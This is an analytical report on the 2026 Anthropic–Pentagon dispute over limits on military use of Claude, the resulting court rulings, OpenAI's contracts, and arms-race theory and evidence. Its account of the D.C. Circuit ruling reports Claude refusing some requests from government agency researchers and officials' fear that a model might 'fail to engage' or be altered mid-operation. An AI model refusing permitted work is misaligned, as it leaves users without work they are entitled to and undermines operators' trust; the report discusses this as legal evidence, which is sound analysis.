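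The Pentagon also worried that, because a developer shapes a model's behaviour in training, a restriction might exist in the model as well as in the contract, and users might discover it only when the model refused. Michael applied this worry to the whole defence industry in a CNBC interview on 20 November, according to Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). He argued that the Pentagon's suppliers develop weapons, so a model they can't use for weapons is a risk to the supply chain. However, he described Anthropic's terms as ruling out weapons development and battlefield management in general, which is much broader than the two limits in the court record.

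Anthropic could reply that declining to sell a product for one purpose is not a veto if the buyer can go to another supplier, and that Amodei had offered to help the Pentagon switch. He had also said publicly that the Pentagon, not private companies, makes military decisions. On autonomous weapons, the company's position looks much like that of any manufacturer who warns that a product is unfit for a certain job. Its position on surveillance is harder to defend in this way, because whether the law is adequate is a political question on which Anthropic has no special expertise. Its best answer is that nobody is obliged to help with something they think the law should forbid but doesn't.

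The charge that a developer's refusal amounts to a veto was strongest while Claude was the only AI tool the Pentagon permitted in classified settings, because a refusal then would have left the military with no ready substitute there. But the Pentagon had created that dependence itself, as Michael more or less conceded when he called reliance on a single model a mistake.

Anthropic had little power over a model it had already delivered. The company gave unrebutted evidence that once Claude was running on the Pentagon's systems, it could not see the department's prompts, alter the model or shut it down. To change the model, Anthropic would have had to train a new one, which the Pentagon would then have tested and approved before using. This partly answers whether the military can keep using a model after its maker withdraws, since in Claude's case the maker could not switch it off. Anthropic's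 leverage lay in deciding whether to supply the next version.

### The California ruling

Anthropic filed two lawsuits on 9 March because Hegseth had acted under two statutes. The case in California concerned section 3252 of title 10 of the US Code, together with Trump's order to all agencies and Hegseth's ban on commercial dealings. Only the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, could hear the challenge under section 4713 of title 41. (Michael accused Anthropic of having shopped for a friendly court in California, Vincent reports.)

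Lin blocked the measures before her on 26 March while the case continued and ruled them unlawful on 27 August. Her ruling first addresses retaliation for speech, which the First Amendment forbids. Anthropic had to show that it had engaged in protected speech, that the government's response would deter an ordinary person from speaking, and that the speech was a substantial reason for the response. The government could still have won by proving that it would have done the same thing without that speech.

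Lin found the motive in the government's own statements. Hegseth had accused Anthropic of "arrogance" and "sanctimonious rhetoric". In a four-page memo of 2 March, the only analysis behind the designation, Michael wrote that the risk had grown partly because the company was behaving in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press".

The government answered that Anthropic's refusal of the contract term would have led to the same result even if the company had kept quiet. Lin did not believe this, partly because the government's lawyers had argued in its filings that Anthropic might secretly alter its models whatever contract it signed. If the Pentagon really feared that, accepting its terms on 27 February would not have prevented what followed, so the refusal could not fully explain it.

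She also found that the government had denied Anthropic due process by giving it no warning and no chance to respond. A response might have mattered, because Michael's memo rested on a mistaken warning that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behaviour during an operation. He repeated the warning in a sworn statement on 17 March but dropped it from his next statement a week later. The government eventually conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings are opaque, which left only its claim that it could not trust Anthropic.

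The statute, Section 3252, concerns the risk that an "adversary" may sabotage or otherwise subvert a national security system. Lin read this as covering hidden attacks, not open disagreement about a contract, and found nothing to suggest that Anthropic would commit sabotage. Hegseth had also skipped steps that the law requires. His letters to Congress did not discuss less drastic measures, and the risk assessment came from Michael, who was then negotiating with Anthropic, rather than from the under secretary for intelligence.

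The government's lawyers did not defend the ban on all commercial activity with Anthropic and conceded that no statute authorized it. Anthropic lost on one claim, that Trump's order violated the separation of powers, because it had not argued the point adequately. Lin's ruling left the Pentagon free to choose any AI supplier.

### The D.C. Circuit ruling

The appeals court was less sympathetic. On 8 April it refused to suspend the section 4713 designation, but agreed to hear the case quickly. According to MeriTalk, the judges weighed "a relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against judicial control of how the military buys vital AI during a war. On 25 September the court upheld the designation by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote the opinion and Judge Neomi Rao joined it. Trump had appointed both, according to the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic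 loses bid to block Pentagon’s ‘supply chain risk’ designation*.

Section 4713 comes from the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. It covers the risk that "any person" may sabotage a product, maliciously introduce an unwanted function, extract data, "or otherwise manipulate" the product's design or operation. Anthropic argued that the surrounding words give "manipulate" a hostile meaning. The majority disagreed and took the word to mean roughly to arrange or control. According to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*, training Claude to decline certain tasks is manipulation on that reading, whatever the developer's reasons.

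The judges next asked whether Hegseth's conclusion about the risk was reasonable. The law firm Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) explains that the judges resolved ambiguities in the law in the government's favour because national security was at stake. As evidence, they relied on Claude's refusal of some requests from researchers at a government agency and on a dispute over whether Anthropic's terms allowed the use of Claude in an overseas military operation. Katsas concluded that the department could reasonably fear that a critical defence system supported by Claude might "fail to engage".

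Both pieces of evidence look weaker in Lin's account. The refusals appear to have happened at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which was using the ordinary commercial version of Claude, and Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem. Amodei had also told the Pentagon before the designation that Anthropic did not object to the operation. But the majority asked only whether the fear was reasonable, and past refusals of any kind make future refusals somewhat more plausible.

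Anthropic's constitutional claims failed too. The Pentagon had not given the company the advance notice that the statute requires, but according to Mondaq, the majority treated this as a harmless error and found that Anthropic had a fair chance to contest the decision afterwards. On free speech, the majority accepted that Anthropic had spoken on a protected subject and had been harmed, but found that the speech had not caused the harm, because the Pentagon had excluded the company for refusing a contract term.

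Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson, a George H.W. Bush appointee, dissented. At the May hearing, she had said that "for the life of me" she saw no evidence of maliciousness by the company, Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reports. In her view, Congress wrote the 2018 law to address threats such as sabotage by foreign adversaries, and the law requires malicious intent. She warned that contractors would now have to accept the secretary's demands or risk being labeled national security threats, according to MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation*.

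Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) extends Henderson's worry with examples. A logistics contractor might refuse to send staff into a war zone without protection, or a cloud provider might threaten to cut off a customer who doesn't pay. Either could disrupt a military system, so either might count as a risk if motive doesn't matter. The secretary would still have to find that excluding the supplier was necessary for national security, but that would give the supplier little protection if courts defer to him on that question.

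### Why the courts disagreed

The wording of the statutes explains only part of the split. Section 3252 requires an "adversary", while section 4713 applies to "any person", so a government that fails to show hostile intent can lose under section 3252 and win under section 4713 on the same facts. The D.C. Circuit did not dispute Lin's reading of section 3252.

But the judges also disagreed about why the government had acted, a question that doesn't depend on the statutes. Lin reviewed a wider set of measures, including a presidential order to every agency and a ban on private business, both of which officials had announced on social media with a string of insults. The appeals court reviewed an exclusion from Pentagon work, which looks more like an ordinary decision to stop buying from a supplier.

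Michael's email of 4 March supports either view. His willingness to sign a contract suggests that the refused term was the real obstacle, as the majority thought. It also suggests that he did not think Anthropic was likely to commit sabotage, which was Lin's point. His memo lists both the contract dispute and the statements to the press, so the government probably had mixed motives, and the outcome depended on how hard each court pressed it to show that the refusal alone would have been enough.

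### The request for a rehearing

On 13 October Anthropic asked the D.C. Circuit to rehear its case, before either the same three judges or the full court. It argued that the majority had turned a law about hostile foreign actors into one that could reach every government contractor (The Vanguard USA, *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*). Former CIA director Leon Panetta and a group of Catholic theologians supported the request (Foretek, 2026, *Catholic Scholars, Ex-Nat'l Security Officials Back Anthropic*). The government opposed it on 18 November, saying that the case raised no broadly significant legal question (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*).

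Full-court rehearings are rare, but the dissent and the conflict with California improve the odds here. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks a rehearing is likely because the full court has reversed panel rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. News reports up to early December 2026 mention no decision on the request.

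In the meantime, the section 4713 designation remains in force, although it is much narrower than Hegseth's original announcement. It can stop a contractor from using Claude in Pentagon work but does not automatically stop it from using Claude in its other business, according to Mondaq. As of 19 October, the department had not posted a formal exclusion order in the government's contracting database, a step that Steptoe considers necessary for applying the ban broadly.

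### What OpenAI accepted

OpenAI reached its agreement for classified networks on the day Trump and Hegseth moved against Anthropic. Hegseth's January policy required an "any lawful use" clause in such contracts, and the eight agreements of May 2026 used similar language, so OpenAI presumably accepted some version of it. The agreement's safeguards are less clear. In a leaked message to his staff, Amodei dismissed the deal's "safety layer" as "safety theater". He was an angry competitor writing within hours of losing the Pentagon's business, so his remark is weak evidence about the contract.

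The principles OpenAI published in July 2026 rule out mass domestic surveillance and directing autonomous weapons, which sounds very close to what Anthropic had asked for. But the principles bind the Pentagon only if the contract incorporates them, and the public cannot check this because of the redactions. OpenAI may have obtained much the same protections in a form the Pentagon could tolerate, or it may have stated limits the Pentagon is free to ignore.

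The best-known clause in OpenAI's contracts called for models with "minimal refusal rates". It appeared in one version, numbered P00003, of a different contract, an expansion of OpenAI's 2025 prototype deal. OpenAI and the Pentagon both deny agreeing to this, and OpenAI told The Intercept that it had rejected the wording in a draft.

This is uncertain. The Intercept had asked only for final, signed contracts, and none of the documents it received was marked as a draft. A separate paper both sides signed on 6 February indicates that OpenAI agreed that day to an expanded version of P00003. When The Intercept asked whether the document with the clause was the final one, a Justice Department lawyer confirmed that it was. Hours later, after reporters had contacted OpenAI, the lawyer told the reporters to disregard that answer because the Pentagon needed more time to investigate. An aide to Michael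 suggested that the records office and the people who knew what the parties had signed had miscommunicated. This is all consistent with a clerical mistake that confused two versions with the same number, and publishing the signed text would settle the matter.

Even on OpenAI's account, the Pentagon wanted both a contract without limits and a model that rarely refuses requests. If that account is true, a developer privately rejected the Pentagon's clause, got it removed and faced no reported penalty. The contrast with Anthropic's treatment may mean that this clause mattered less to the Pentagon than "any lawful use" did, but it also fits Lin's conclusion that officials were punishing Anthropic for arguing with them in public.

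### What the refusal cost

Anthropic lost a contract worth up to $200 million and its place on the Pentagon's classified networks. The company estimated that the full set of measures would cut its revenue from defence contractors and related customers by 50 to 100 percent and its total 2026 revenue by several billion dollars. More than a hundred business customers told the company they were worried about being associated with it, and one partner switched to a rival model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration. These figures come from Anthropic, which had an incentive to stress the damage in court, but the government did not rebut the revenue estimate.

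The company still did very well in 2026. On 19 November it raised $81.3 billion in the largest stock market listing on record, according to Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude*. Parts of the government also continued to want its products. In April, weeks after the designation, senior White House officials were discussing how to work with Anthropic on Mythos, a new model that is very good at finding security flaws in software. The National Security Agency was already deploying it, according to news reports. A developer that had a weaker product or relied mainly on defence contracts would have had a much harder time.

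The courts did much to limit the damage. Lin's first order came 27 days after the announcements and blocked the ban across all federal agencies and the ban on dealings with military contractors, the two measures that most threatened the company. Neither court questioned the Pentagon's right to choose another supplier, so a developer that refuses the military's terms should expect to lose at least the Pentagon's business. Anthropic kept its limits, and the Pentagon never got Claude without them. Hegseth did not carry out his threat to use the Defense Production Act, so no court has yet decided whether the government could have forced Anthropic to supply it.

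## How could these ties speed up an arms race?

A Chinese official who learns that eight American firms have agreed to supply AI for the Pentagon's classified networks can't easily find out whether the models will mostly draft reports or mostly pick targets. The official may think it safer to plan for targeting. If enough officials in both countries reason this way, each country will develop AI faster in response to the other.

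### The security dilemma

*Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, by the political scientist Robert Jervis (1978), gives the best-known account of this problem. Jervis starts from the fact that no authority can enforce promises between states. Two governments may both be content with things as they are and still distrust each other, because leaders change their minds and can't bind their successors. So each looks for ways to protect itself, and many of these make the other less safe. Britain, for example, needed a navy to keep its shipping lanes open, but that navy could also raid other countries' coasts and cut off their trade, whatever the British intended.

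Leaders who don't understand the security dilemma make it worse. A government that sees its own weapons as plainly defensive thinks only an aggressor could object to them, so it takes a rival's reaction as proof of hostility and arms further. Jervis's example is Dean Acheson, the American secretary of state, who told the Senate in 1949 that any country claiming the NATO treaty was aimed at it should remember the biblical line that the guilty flee when nobody pursues them. Americans who regard defence work by AI developers as protection for democracies could easily misread Chinese reactions in the same way.

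Some rivals really are aggressive, though. Jervis points out that British governments in the 1930s treated Hitler as an insecure leader with limited grievances, with disastrous results. If China's leaders want much more than safety, American restraint will not satisfy them.

The severity of the dilemma depends on two things. One is whether attack or defence has the advantage. For arms races, the cost of answering a rival's build-up matters most. Jervis makes this argument without figures, so the ones here are invented. Suppose 50 cents of defence offsets each dollar a rival spends on forces that could attack. If one side adds $1 billion, the other restores its safety with $500 million. The first side may answer with $250 million, and so on, but all the later rounds together never exceed another $1 billion. If offsetting a dollar instead takes $1.20, every round is bigger than the last.

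The other factor is whether rivals can tell defensive weapons from offensive ones. When they can, a state can protect itself without alarming others, peaceful states can recognize each other, and a state that starts buying weapons for an attack gives others some warning. In Jervis's example, land-based nuclear missiles can destroy one another in their silos, so neither side can ignore the other's building programme. Missiles on submarines are little use for attacking other submarines, so neither side has a military need to respond when the other builds more.

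Jervis combines the two conditions into four possible worlds:

| | Attack has the advantage | Defence has the advantage |
|---|---|---|
| **Rivals can't tell defence from attack** | Doubly dangerous, with arms races likely | The dilemma exists, but peaceful states can often all be safe |
| **Rivals can tell defence from attack** | No dilemma, but aggression is possible | Doubly stable |

People can also be wrong about which world they live in. Trenches and machine guns heavily favoured defence, but before 1914 European leaders believed that attack had a great advantage, and they raced to arm and mobilize. In Jervis's view, they could have lived in the doubly stable world if they had understood their own technology. Officials' beliefs about AGI may likewise affect an arms race as much as its actual capabilities.

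### How far does AI meet those conditions?

AI meant for defence is hard to tell from AI meant for attack, Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe argue in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025), a collection of essays from Perry World House and the research organization RAND. Software that plans a company's deliveries can also coordinate a swarm of drones, and such software is in use throughout the economy and the military. To find out what a model was for, an inspector would need to see code and data that might expose commercial and military secrets. Nuclear inspectors had an easier job, because a visit to a power station reveals little about the rest of a country's forces.

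Vaynman and Volpe think that governments could make military AI easier to distinguish from civilian AI. In the 1960s, the United States and the Soviet Union deployed long-range missiles and space rockets in much the same way. By the 1970s, they had moved the missiles into hardened underground silos while space rockets stayed above ground, so outsiders could tell them apart. Armies could similarly run military AI on separate hardware and isolated networks. Developers' ties to armies blur the distinction when a company sells the same general model to banks and to an army. Building a separate military version on a closed network makes the distinction clearer, but this only helps if the rival can see that the two versions are separate.

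Nobody knows yet whether AI favours attack or defence. In *AI and International Security*, an OpenAI paper that draws on interviews with national security leaders, Pruet, Makanju and colleagues (2026) treat this question as open, along with whether AI could give one country a decisive advantage. They imagine that by 2030 AI makes progress in undersea sensing ten times as fast. By 2040 the world would then have about a century's worth of new technology for finding submarines. That would threaten the submarine-based weapons that Jervis thought could remove the pressure behind the nuclear arms race.

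James Fearon, another contributor to Kreps and colleagues' collection, doubts that AGI would allow a reliable first strike against a well-prepared nuclear power. The attacker could not test such a complicated operation in the real world, and the defender could use decoys, move its forces unpredictably and keep important systems off networks. This offers some reassurance about nuclear war but less about hacking, because an attacker can often practise on a copy of the software it wants to break into.

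The pressure to race also depends on how badly a country expects to suffer if it falls behind. Jervis recalls the American argument over a crash programme to build the hydrogen bomb. Opponents thought the United States had enough of a safety margin to survive a Soviet lead, while supporters thought a Soviet lead would almost certainly bring catastrophe. The argument over AGI is very similar. An official who thinks being a year behind would be unpleasant but survivable can wait to see what the other side does, but one who agrees with Aschenbrenner that AGI brings an overwhelming military advantage will find it very hard to wait.

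Government help against spies should alarm a rival much less than joint development of models for "warfighting." As Karl Mueller observes in the same collection, most measures that protect AI facilities from attack add little offensive power. Models built for warfighting could be used against the rival.

### A model of the race

Jervis's theory explains why states arm against each other, but it can't be used to calculate how a race affects the safety of a new technology. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a small mathematical model for calculating this.

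Several teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each has a capability level and chooses a safety level, s, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and another team's success at 1 − e, where e is enmity. A team with e = 0 doesn't care which team succeeds, while a team with e = 1 thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

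Now take two teams that know each other's capabilities, with the leader ahead by D. If the leader chooses safety s, the trailing team can overtake only by cutting its own safety to just below s − D. Winning that way is worth about s − D to the trailing team, because that is the chance that its AI works. Letting the leader win is worth s(1 − e). So the trailing team cuts its safety and overtakes if

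s − D > s(1 − e), which simplifies to s > D/e.

The leader can therefore choose complete safety if D is at least as large as e. Otherwise the highest safety level it can choose is D/e, which leaves a risk of disaster of 1 − D/e. Armstrong and colleagues state this result without writing out the inequality, but it follows from the payoffs they assume.

Suppose the lead (D) is 0.2 and enmity (e) is 0.5. The leader can keep its safety level at 0.4, which leaves a 60% risk of disaster. If it tried for 0.6, the trailing team could win with a safety level just under 0.4. That would give the trailing team an expected payoff of just under 0.4, more than the 0.3 it gets from letting the leader win. If enmity rises to 0.8, the leader has to cut its safety level to 0.25, and the risk rises to 75%. If the lead then doubles to 0.4, the leader can raise its safety level to 0.5, and the risk falls to 50%.

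The paper does not discuss military contracts, so applying its model to developers' ties is an extension. The ties could plausibly raise both enmity (e) and the size of the lead (D). A company may come to see its foreign rival as an enemy's supplier rather than a competitor, which raises e. Government help may also let the leader pull further ahead, which raises D. Since only the ratio of the two matters, the ties reduce the risk only if D grows by a larger percentage than e. For instance, if the ties raise e from 0.5 to 0.8, D has to rise from 0.2 to more than 0.32.

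It's far from obvious that ties would have this effect. D is the gap between the top two teams, and both may be American. In July 2025 the Pentagon awarded contracts to four American developers, and help that reaches all of them equally doesn't change the gaps between them. If the runner-up is Chinese, American help widens the gap at first, but the Chinese government may respond by helping its own developers. The gap could then end up about the same size as before, with the two countries more hostile to each other.

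### Information and the number of teams

Armstrong and colleagues also worked out what happens when teams know less, and when there are more of them. They assume that each team's capability falls at random between 0 and some maximum, where a low maximum means that cutting corners matters more than skill. With a maximum of 1 and enmity of 0.5, their formulas give the following risks of disaster:

| What each team knows | Two teams | Five teams |
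|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability, not even its own | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own capability | 56% | 72% |
| Everyone's capability | 42% | 67% |

The race is safest when no team knows where it stands, because a team then can't tell whether cutting its safety a little would make it win. A team that knows it is weak has more reason to take that risk. When every team knows where all the teams stand, the danger comes from close races, which become more common as teams are added. The average gap between first and second place is a third with two teams and a sixth with five.

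More teams can make the race safer if each team knows only its own capability and skill matters much more than cutting corners on safety. In that case, only weak teams cut corners, and the best team in a large group is rarely weak. But in most of the situations Armstrong and colleagues consider, they would rather see teams merge.

After its dispute with Anthropic, the Pentagon decided to buy from several companies, which is sensible for a buyer that fears losing a supplier. But if the extra business turns another company into a serious contender for AGI, the model implies that this will usually make the race more dangerous.

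The percentages illustrate how the parts of the model interact and are not forecasts. The model assumes that more safety always means less speed, which may be wrong. A commenter in *ai arms race*, on the discussion site LessWrong, suggested that developers may need some kinds of safety to make an AI that works at all. In the model, two equally capable teams with even slight enmity cut their safety to zero, but real teams would presumably see the danger and talk to each other. The model also doesn't specify how much time a team gains by cutting safety, which could be a week or a decade.

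The ties between developers and governments could add speed through at least five channels. Each depends on a condition that may not hold.

### Money and demand

Defence money speeds up AGI development only if a developer spends it on work it could not otherwise have afforded. The four contracts of July 2025 were worth at most $200 million each. By comparison, Anthropic told the court in California that the government's measures could cost it several billion dollars of revenue in 2026 alone. A company with revenue on that scale is probably limited by things other than money.

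A government's promise to buy future models may speed up a race more than its payments do. If investors think the government will always want the next model, they may finance a data centre they would otherwise consider too risky. This would happen only if they had real doubts about civilian demand and believed the government's promise. But defence work can also slow a developer down, because engineers who adapt a model for a classified network are not working on its successor.

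How other countries react to a contract doesn't depend on the contract's size. But if each government's response is smaller than the one before, as when defence is cheap, the extra spending soon tapers off.

### Priority for power and chips

Miles Brundage, who writes about AI policy, assumes in Kreps and colleagues' collection that private companies will continue to lead AI development with growing help from governments. He expects that help to include security assistance, subsidies and faster construction of data centres. Faster construction seems likelier to accelerate AGI than paying for software, at least where developers have plenty of money but can't get enough chips or electricity. The US government already has some of the powers it would need. The Defense Production Act, which Hegseth threatened to use against Anthropic, also allows officials to put defence orders ahead of civilian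 ones.

Government priority for frontier developers helps only with shortages that a government can relieve. Officials can approve a power station sooner, but they can't quickly create a new chip factory. Moving chips from one developer to another changes the gap between them but not the total supply. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, this reduces the danger if the chips go to the leader and increases it if they go to the runner-up. Moving chips from ordinary businesses to frontier developers could make AGI arrive sooner, but it would set back whatever those businesses were doing.

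Rivals will notice this kind of help more easily than a software contract, because large data centres occupy land and use huge amounts of electricity. Pruet and colleagues consider it an open question whether computing power will become a decisive resource for national power. If governments decide that it is, they may start to count each other's chips as they once counted battleships. Brundage sees an advantage in this visibility, since states that can observe each other's data centres have a starting point for checking whether the others are keeping an AI agreement.

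### Exemption from regulation

A government that depends on AI for its defence has a reason to spare developers from rules that slow them down. It can exempt them openly, or legislators can decide not to pass a rule because they fear losing to China. Either choice speeds up development only if the rule would have caused a delay. Waiving a planning requirement for a power line may bring AGI forward without making the AI itself less safe, but waiving a test for dangerous capabilities affects safety directly.

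The argument for exemptions is strongest when a rule binds only one side. Armstrong and colleagues left regulators out of their model, but one is easy to add. In the earlier race, with a lead of 0.2 and enmity of 0.5, the risk of disaster was 60%. If a regulator required a safety level of at least 0.5 from both teams, the trailing team couldn't go below 0.5, so the leader could keep its safety at 0.7 and still win, and the risk would fall to 30%.

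If the rule binds only the leader, the trailing team can win with a safety level of just under 0.3. The risk then rises to about 70%, and the less careful team gets the AI. People who warn that strict American rules would help China are worried about something like this, but their argument holds only if China is close behind. A leader with a big enough advantage can obey the rule and still win. If the nearest rival is another American company, American law can bind both, so the case for an exemption is much weaker.

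### Secrecy

Sarah Kreps argues that AI intensifies the security dilemma because states can't easily observe each other's progress. Satellites can photograph missiles, but much of what matters in AI is in data, code and private computing clusters. When states can't tell what a rival has, they assume the worst. Even full access to a model might not reveal everything it can do, because, as Pruet and colleagues note, some models can do much harder tasks when they use more computing power to answer.

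Secrecy only has this effect if the rival knows there is a secret, because a programme that nobody has heard of provokes no response. The Pentagon's agreements are close to the worst combination of publicity and secrecy, since the department announced which companies would work on its classified networks but kept the terms secret. A Chinese analyst can see that something important is happening but has to guess what the agreements allow.

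This is compatible with Armstrong and colleagues' finding that ignorance makes a race safer, because the teams in their model know the range of possible capabilities and never imagine that a rival is closer than it probably is. Frightened officials often make that mistake. Suppose that a leading team is ahead by 0.2 but believes the gap is only 0.05. With enmity of 0.5, it will cut its safety from 0.4 to 0.1, which raises the risk of disaster from 60% to 90%. Armstrong and colleagues add that secrecy can get in the way of building trust, which makes it harder to agree on a way out of the race.

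Vaynman and Volpe expect major breakthroughs to remain fairly visible, because the companies that make them have strong commercial reasons to publicize them. If so, a government's work with commercial developers may frighten rivals less than a secret government laboratory would. This advantage lasts only while the public can buy something close to the best model. If developers reserved their most capable systems for classified customers, outsiders would lose their best evidence of what those systems could do.

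### A lobby with an interest in continuing

An arms race can also continue because people make a living from it. Jervis observed that peaceful states find it especially hard to cooperate when pressure from a military-industrial complex makes them value weapons for their own sake. AI developers with large defence contracts would likewise have a reason to oppose an agreement that reduced demand for military AI. Officials whose budgets and careers had grown with that demand might also have one.

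Developers also influence how threatening the race looks. Mueller advises a country that leads in AI not to exaggerate what AGI could do for its armed forces, because this may frighten a rival into attacking. He doubts that the US government could follow this advice well, since companies that want investment have strong incentives to exaggerate and a louder voice on the subject. The Pentagon also asks developers, under its contracts, to forecast risks from coming models. This adds to the problem because a company might then help define the threat that its next product is supposed to meet.

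This can speed up the race only if officials rely on the companies' account and have no good way to check it, and if the companies gain more from the race than they lose. A developer with mostly civilian customers might lose far more from a war or a collapse in trade than it could earn from military sales. Some companies may even welcome restrictions. Vaynman and Volpe argue that developers could profit from common standards for military AI if complying let them charge governments more and kept them from being shut out of valuable markets. A start-up that sells almost only to the Pentagon has much less reason to want the Pentagon to buy less.

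## Is there evidence that the ties have sped up AI development?

Military ties could speed up AI in several ways, and money is the easiest to check. *Pentagon Awards Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI Contracts* (Bowden, 2025) reported that the Pentagon's four contracts of July 2025 were worth at most $200 million each and ran for two years. A developer that collected the full amount would have earned an average of $100 million a year.

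### How large is the military money?

At the end of 2025, OpenAI's revenue was running at over $20 billion a year and Anthropic's at about $9 billion. Revenue has grown so fast that the military share depends heavily on the date one picks:

| Revenue, at an annual rate | Amount | $100 million as a share |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, first half of 2025 | $2.3 billion | 4.3% |
| Anthropic, end of 2025 | $9 billion | 1.1% |
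| OpenAI, end of 2025 | $20 billion | 0.5% |
| Anthropic, third quarter of 2026 | $67 billion | 0.15% |

The first row uses double the half-year figure from Anthropic's stock market prospectus, as given in Kahawatungu's *Anthropic S-1 IPO Filing* (2026). The last row uses four times the quarterly revenue of $16.8 billion reported in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, by the blogger thezvi. Anthropic had lost its contract by then, so that row shows only what the contract would have been worth. When the Pentagon made the awards, $100 million a year was a useful sum for Anthropic. By the end of the year it was about 1% of revenue, and that share would have kept shrinking.

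The sum is smaller still compared with computing costs. Anthropic spent $8.95 billion on computing and infrastructure in the first half of 2026, according to The Indian Express' *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* (2026). At that rate, about $49 million a day, the entire $200 million would have lasted four days. Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta put about $410 billion into capital projects in 2025 and planned about $725 billion for 2026, by the Financial Times' count. All four contracts together came to at most $400 million a year, about a thousandth of the 2025 figure.

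The undisclosed payments under the classified agreements of 2026 could be larger. But the military would have to pay OpenAI $2 billion a year to match even a tenth of the company's revenue at the end of 2025. That is 20 times the most OpenAI could have earned in a year from the earlier contract. *The rise of the military-technology complex*, published by the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, reports that the Defense Department earmarked more than $5.8 billion in the last fiscal year for nine AI firms, some of which were included because they own large stakes in contract winners. Although this total covers all the firms' work for the department, it equals only 1.4% of what the four big technology companies invested in 2025.

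Defence money has mattered more in the past. Fairchild Semiconductor had military contracts to make silicon transistors in the late 1950s, when there were few other customers for them. The Pentagon's research agency later paid for the foundations of the internet. In 2025, by contrast, the Pentagon was buying something that businesses already wanted. In its announcement, the CDAO said the aim was to speed up the Pentagon's own adoption of AI, and the office's head spoke of "commercially available solutions".

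Anthropic's case suggests that investors can do without the prospect of future government business, though they might value that prospect more than the payments themselves. In May 2026, about two months after the Pentagon designated it a supply-chain risk, the company raised private money at a valuation of $965 billion, according to a CNBC report that Kahawatungu cites. However, Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, notes that the company's later prospectus listed the Pentagon among the risks to its business. By thezvi's estimate, Anthropic had raised $141 billion in total and still had $131 billion on hand.

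### Did progress speed up after the contracts?

Epoch AI, a research group that measures AI progress, combines many tests into one capabilities index. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 on it, and GPT-5 scores 150. The best score began to rise about 90% faster in April 2024, according to Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*. That was 15 months before the Pentagon's contracts.

A new training method explains the April 2024 speed-up better than military ties do. The speed-up roughly coincided with the rise of reasoning models, which work through a problem in steps before answering. Developers were also making more use of reinforcement learning, a kind of training that rewards a model for getting things right. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found a speed-up on three of four measures, all of them weighted towards mathematics and programming, where a computer can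 check the answers. OpenAI had dropped its ban on military work three months before the speed-up, so the ties could be said to have come first, but dropping a ban doesn't bring in money or computing power.

AI progress, as measured by the scores Epoch AI publishes, hardly sped up when the contracts arrived. The record score rose from 136.6 in September 2024 to 147.5 in June 2025, or 14.6 points a year. Over the next 12 months, which included the contracts and most of the classified agreements, it rose to 162.5, or 15.0 points a year.

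This makes it unlikely that the contracts greatly sped up the whole field, but a smaller effect is still possible. Progress might have slowed in 2025 without government support, in which case a steady trend would hide the effect. Developers may also have expanded earlier because they expected the government to become a customer. And if the ties help mainly by speeding up construction of power stations and data centres, the effect on models may take years to appear.

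Public scores also leave out models that a company hasn't released. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data in 2026. It estimated that the scores of Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a range of 1.5 to 2.8, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. Globaia, a site that charts trends in AI, puts the rates at about 15 points a year before October 2025 and 29 since. The acceleration is visible only when unreleased models are included, and thezvi concedes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that anyone looking only at released models could argue that nothing much had changed.

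Although October 2025 is three months after the contracts, METR attributes most of the recent acceleration to Anthropic's researchers using AI to work faster, and it rules out faster growth in training computation. The timing within 2026 also doesn't fit the military explanation, because Anthropic finished training the new internal models between July and October, months after the Pentagon had begun removing Anthropic's products.

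METR's estimate has weaknesses. Globaia reports that the speed-up falls to 1.4 times if other companies' models are added to the earlier trend. Anthropic also redacted much of the evidence. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* quotes one of Anthropic's founders conceding that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. But Anthropic had no obvious reason to hide a Pentagon contribution from a report on how fast it was developing AI.

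### What happened to Anthropic after the break

The designation also offers a rough natural experiment, since Anthropic lost its closest tie to the military while its rivals kept theirs. Anthropic took in about $4.7 billion in the first quarter of 2026, which ended four weeks after the designation. It took in $11.6 billion in the second quarter and $16.8 billion in the third, three and a half times as much as in the first. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic Files for IPO at up to $2 Trillion Valuation* (2026) attributes the second-quarter growth mainly to software developers and businesses.

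Anthropic's revenue growth after the break doesn't establish that military ties don't matter. The break was incomplete, because a judge blocked the harshest measures within a month and the National Security Agency kept deploying Anthropic's Mythos model. Anthropic might also have grown faster without the break. Revenue is only a loose guide to the pace of research, although it pays for the computing power that research needs.

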